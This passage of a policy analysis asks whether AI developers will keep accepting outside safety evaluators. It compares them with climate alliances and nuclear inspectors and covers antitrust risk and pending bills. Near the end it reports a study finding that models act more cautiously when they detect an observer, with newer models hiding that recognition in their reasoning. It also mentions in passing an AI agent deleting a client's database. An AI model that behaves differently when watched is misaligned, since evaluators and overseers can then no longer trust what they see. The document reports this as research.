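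| Anthropic appoints Faculty, September 2026 | Commitment partly kept | Terms on access and reporting were unsettled in October |
| Anthropic seeks approval over new evaluators' reports, October 2026 | Narrower terms | It says evaluators it already knows keep full control |

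## How far the climate cases carry over to AI

The climate record seems to predict that AI developers will back away from outside validation once it becomes demanding. That argument rests on five premises:

- Stricter criteria drove companies out of the climate schemes.
- A stricter check would cost AI developers about as much as stricter criteria cost banks and insurers.
- It would expose developers to similar legal risk.
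- It would bring them similar political pressure.
- Leaving would cost them as little as it cost the banks.

The prediction can hold even if one or two of these fail. Developers might leave because of the cost of the check even if it carried no legal risk, or because of legal and political pressure even if the check cost them nothing. In both cases, they must lose little by leaving.

### Did stricter criteria cause the climate exits?

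The largest exits don't fit well with the idea that companies leave when rules get stricter. The six big US banks stayed in the NZBA for months after it tightened its rules and left only after an election. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after the NZBA loosened its rules. The SBTi's register kept growing after the SBTi removed 239 commitments.

Some evidence supports the premise that stricter criteria push companies out. Such criteria gave opponents something to quote, as the insurers' protocol did, and BlackRock's US parent left Climate Action 100+ before it had to accept new terms. But BlackRock's international business stayed under those terms. The record therefore supports a narrower claim, that stricter criteria push companies out when the commitment is joint and a hostile government can punish it. For AI, this means the premises about law and politics matter more than the one about cost.

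### The cost of a stricter check

A bank pays little to have a target checked and much more to meet it. Similarly, letting evaluators in takes some of an AI developer's staff time and risks a leak, but acting on their findings could cost far more. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a month and expects a new model to raise that by 10 percent. If a finding delays the model by two months, the developer loses $800 million. By comparison, 20 evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year.

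A delay also lets rivals get ahead. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, if a developer stopped for two months, its rivals' systems would by then handle tasks about 40 percent longer than when it stopped. By contrast, a bank that turns away a coal company for two months loses some fees and can then lend to it again. Felstead recalls that a 2023 open letter asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

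So a check that developers had to act on could be a heavier burden for them than the climate criteria were for banks. The agreements so far don't require developers to act on what evaluators report, and the developer still decides what to release. A published finding could still hurt a developer with its customers or in court, but like Race to Zero's easy criteria of 2021, these agreements are little evidence of how companies would respond to harder ones.

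Developers would also bear part of the cost without any outside check. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's argument that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an AI agent deleting a client's database. It is less convincing for models that developers use only internally, or for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face. In those cases, an outside check would add the most and be the most expensive to obey.

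### Agreements to slow down

Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei's September essay called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits, and eventually for a global agreement that included other governments. The law firm Holland & Knight gives an example: developers might agree that once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, its developer must meet set safety requirements before continuing. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power developers use in training and on their use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

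Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down as competitors restricting their output, which is usually unlawful per se. If the court found that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict production, the safety argument would probably not make it lawful. A promise to slow down together looks much worse than a promise to fund safety research together while each developer sets its own timetable.

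Even under the more lenient rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case about an engineering association that banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to accept years of litigation to find out.

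The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are then notified and pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The table combines his assessment of different versions of this scheme with Holland & Knight's view of embedded evaluators.

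| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer slows down by itself | Low | It has no agreement with a rival |
| One developer admits an evaluator | Low | It doesn't need to coordinate with rivals |
| Each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses | Intermediate | A failed test at one developer restricts the output of another |
| Developers sign a joint agreement to pause | High | Competitors promise to limit supply |

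Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause in AI development work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, are also evidence of an agreement among competitors. The climate alliances had the same problem.

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argue that when the leaders of Anthropic's rivals publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, the companies agreed to slow down, and that customers would get less for their money, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual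 accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

Endorsing an essay falls far short of promising a rival to delay a product, so the claim may fail. But Judge Kernodle let the Texas case against the asset managers proceed without direct evidence of an agreement, and even a weak case costs money to defend against. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the claim as a new lawsuit on 8 November.

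### Safe harbours and their limits

According to Holland & Knight, existing safe harbours give only partial protection. The main one is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and award lower damages against those that have notified the government. The Act could help developers that pool their safety research, but it is a poor fit for agreements to do less research, because it was meant to encourage research.

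Federal guidance is also thin. In 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and they did not ask for comments on new ones until February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this statement could be a model for sharing information about flaws in AI systems, but not necessarily for coordinating release dates or the pace of development.

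Officials don't seem eager to offer more. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. According to Mondaq, new guidance would only describe how the agencies intend to use their discretion. It could persuade a judge, but it wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

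Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic about agreements on safety. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing, after working together on cleaner exhaust technology, not to do better than the law required.

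The legal premise therefore holds for a joint slowdown but mostly fails for a developer that decides on its own to admit an evaluator. The two cases would overlap if evaluators verified common standards, as Amodei hopes, because the evaluators would then help enforce an agreement among competitors. A developer that wants to keep its own check legally safe has reason to keep it separate from any joint slowdown.

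### Political pressure

Republican officials attacked the climate alliances for demanding too much, whereas the White House supports outside checks on AI developers. The Accord that President Trump signed encourages such checks. Eleven days earlier, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House wanted the industry to police itself. An official told her that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The official was defending each company's freedom to slow down by itself, which the antitrust rules also allow.

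The support does not extend to a coordinated slowdown. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Clubic reports that David Sacks, who had questioned METR's independence, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Republicans had also used the word "cartel" for the climate alliances.

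Critics also attack the evaluators themselves. Some point to ties between METR staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Others say the evaluators are too close to the companies. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. People in the field say it has always been small, so the most qualified evaluators often have friends or former colleagues at the companies.

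These attacks probably won't make developers give up evaluators, but they could affect which ones developers choose. A developer that wants to avoid a quarrel in Washington might prefer a large contractor with no ties to the movement. Some of these contractors may do the job well. Curi mentions Booz Allen, whose head of AI complains that many existing evaluations measure performance and overlook how often a model writes insecure software. But a developer could also use politics as a respectable reason to choose a more lenient evaluator.

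The federal investigation of AI developers also differs from the climate investigations. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and Axios described the subject as AI safety. Banks could end Texas's reviews of them by leaving the NZBA, but a developer under investigation over safety would gain little by ending its outside evaluations, and might look worse.

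The November elections pushed politics further in this direction. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats also won the attorney general's offices in Texas and Iowa, which had led the attacks on the asset managers and on the SBTi's standard for financial institutions.

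Current support for outside checks is weak evidence that the support will last through the next few years. The banks joined the NZBA in 2021 under a sympathetic president and left as an unsympathetic one was about to take office. If audits delay American models while Chinese developers catch up, politicians who now praise auditors might come to see them as a burden.

### What leaving would cost

The large US banks suffered no visible harm from leaving the NZBA. An AI developer that dismissed its evaluators would attract more attention, since there are only a few leading developers and each has publicly promised some kind of outside check. It might lose recruits who care about safety, and legislators could cite the dismissal as proof that voluntary checks had failed.

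We don't know how much a leading AI developer would lose by refusing outside checks, because none has done so. The nearest case suggests the loss could be small. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and seven months later its rivals' leaders were endorsing its chief executive's safety plan. However, Anthropic replaced the pledge with other commitments, which is different from refusing to be checked.

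A developer also has less need to leave than a member of a climate alliance does. It can renew an agreement so that it covers fewer weeks, models or interviews, and no membership list will show the change. Even if leaving turns out to hurt developers, checks could get weaker over time.

### Differences between the industries

The NZBA had 144 members in October 2024, while six companies that develop AI or supply its chips signed the Accord. When one of six leaves, the rest lose much more than when one of 144 does, so a single exit could start a chain of exits, as in the ten-firm illustration. Members of a small group can also watch one another and settle a dispute in one meeting, though such a meeting might raise antitrust concerns. Downs and colleagues would expect a smaller group to sustain deeper commitments.

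Climate schemes also had more settled criteria than AI audits do. Two analysts with the same data on a bank's loans should calculate about the same financed emissions, even if they disagree about the target. Krywko reports that no standard defines a rigorous AI audit. Until criteria are agreed, stricter ones can't drive developers away, but a developer can narrow a check without breaking a recognised rule, or dismiss a bad result by questioning the method.

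AI developers have a better reason than banks had to limit what outsiders see. They have trade secrets to protect, and a description of how a developer trained its best model could help rivals copy it. Lilian Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The SBTi charges the companies it validates, whereas some AI evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, take no money from the developers they check. That removes one reason to be lenient, but these evaluators still depend on the developers for access.

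AI systems also change faster than emissions targets. The SBTi can validate a target for five years ahead, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. A model may also behave differently for an evaluator. In August, Transluce gave models the same tasks but told them that different kinds of people were talking to them. The effects were small on average, but models told they were talking to an AI developer's employee gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

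A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. Auditors of a power company don't face this problem, since a plant burns the same coal whether or not anyone is checking. Maurice Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect observation, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make a thorough check hard to staff even at a developer that welcomed it.

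### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

The climate alliances may be a biased choice of precedent, because schemes that collapse attract more attention than schemes that last. One counter-example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the safety body that King and Lenox contrasted with Responsible Care. The companies that run US nuclear reactors founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

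About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other operators to watch each plant at work and compare it with the best practice in the industry. INPO then grades the plant, and chief executives learn how theirs compares with the rest. The operators of US nuclear power plants all remained members as INPO raised its expectations over the following decades, so stricter demands evidently don't drive companies out of every voluntary scheme.

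Operators had strong reasons to stay in INPO. Their mutual insurer requires membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO can also report a stubborn operator to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. And operators knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

AI developers share that last worry to some extent, since the attack on Hugging Face brought demands for checks on the whole industry. They lack the other reasons, because no insurer makes an outside evaluation a condition of cover for every developer and no federal agency licenses their models. They also compete much harder than electric utilities did when INPO began. Many utilities had a local monopoly then, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. Curi reports that Musk has suggested American and Chinese developers could review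 each other's models, but some observers think their competition makes this unlikely.

INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes it easier for staff to speak frankly. Embedded evaluators are supposed to publish their main findings. Publication lets outsiders judge a developer, but it also gives the developer more reason to limit what evaluators see. If a scheme copied only INPO's confidentiality, without the backing of an insurer and a regulator, developers would have little reason to stay in it.

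### Laws that could replace goodwill

State law could supply some of that pressure. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give developers that obtained a certificate some protection from lawsuits. California's AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conduct and independence. If developers' goodwill faded, these bills could make voluntary checks more attractive or more trustworthy, but neither would require developers to accept one. Illinois' SB 315 requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits, so it would not depend on their goodwill.

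Felstead argues that a statute requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy among competitors.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence for inadequate work, which matters because developers might otherwise choose the most lenient verifier.

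Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, supports the bill but says officials need more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill could also remove existing protections. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would replace state laws on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. According to a later release from the office, the July text overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and leaves areas such as privacy and child safety to the states. But outside validation matters most for those catastrophic risks.

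Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Rep. Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Her version would require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois could keep any audit duty stricter than the federal one. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, supporters would have to reintroduce it.
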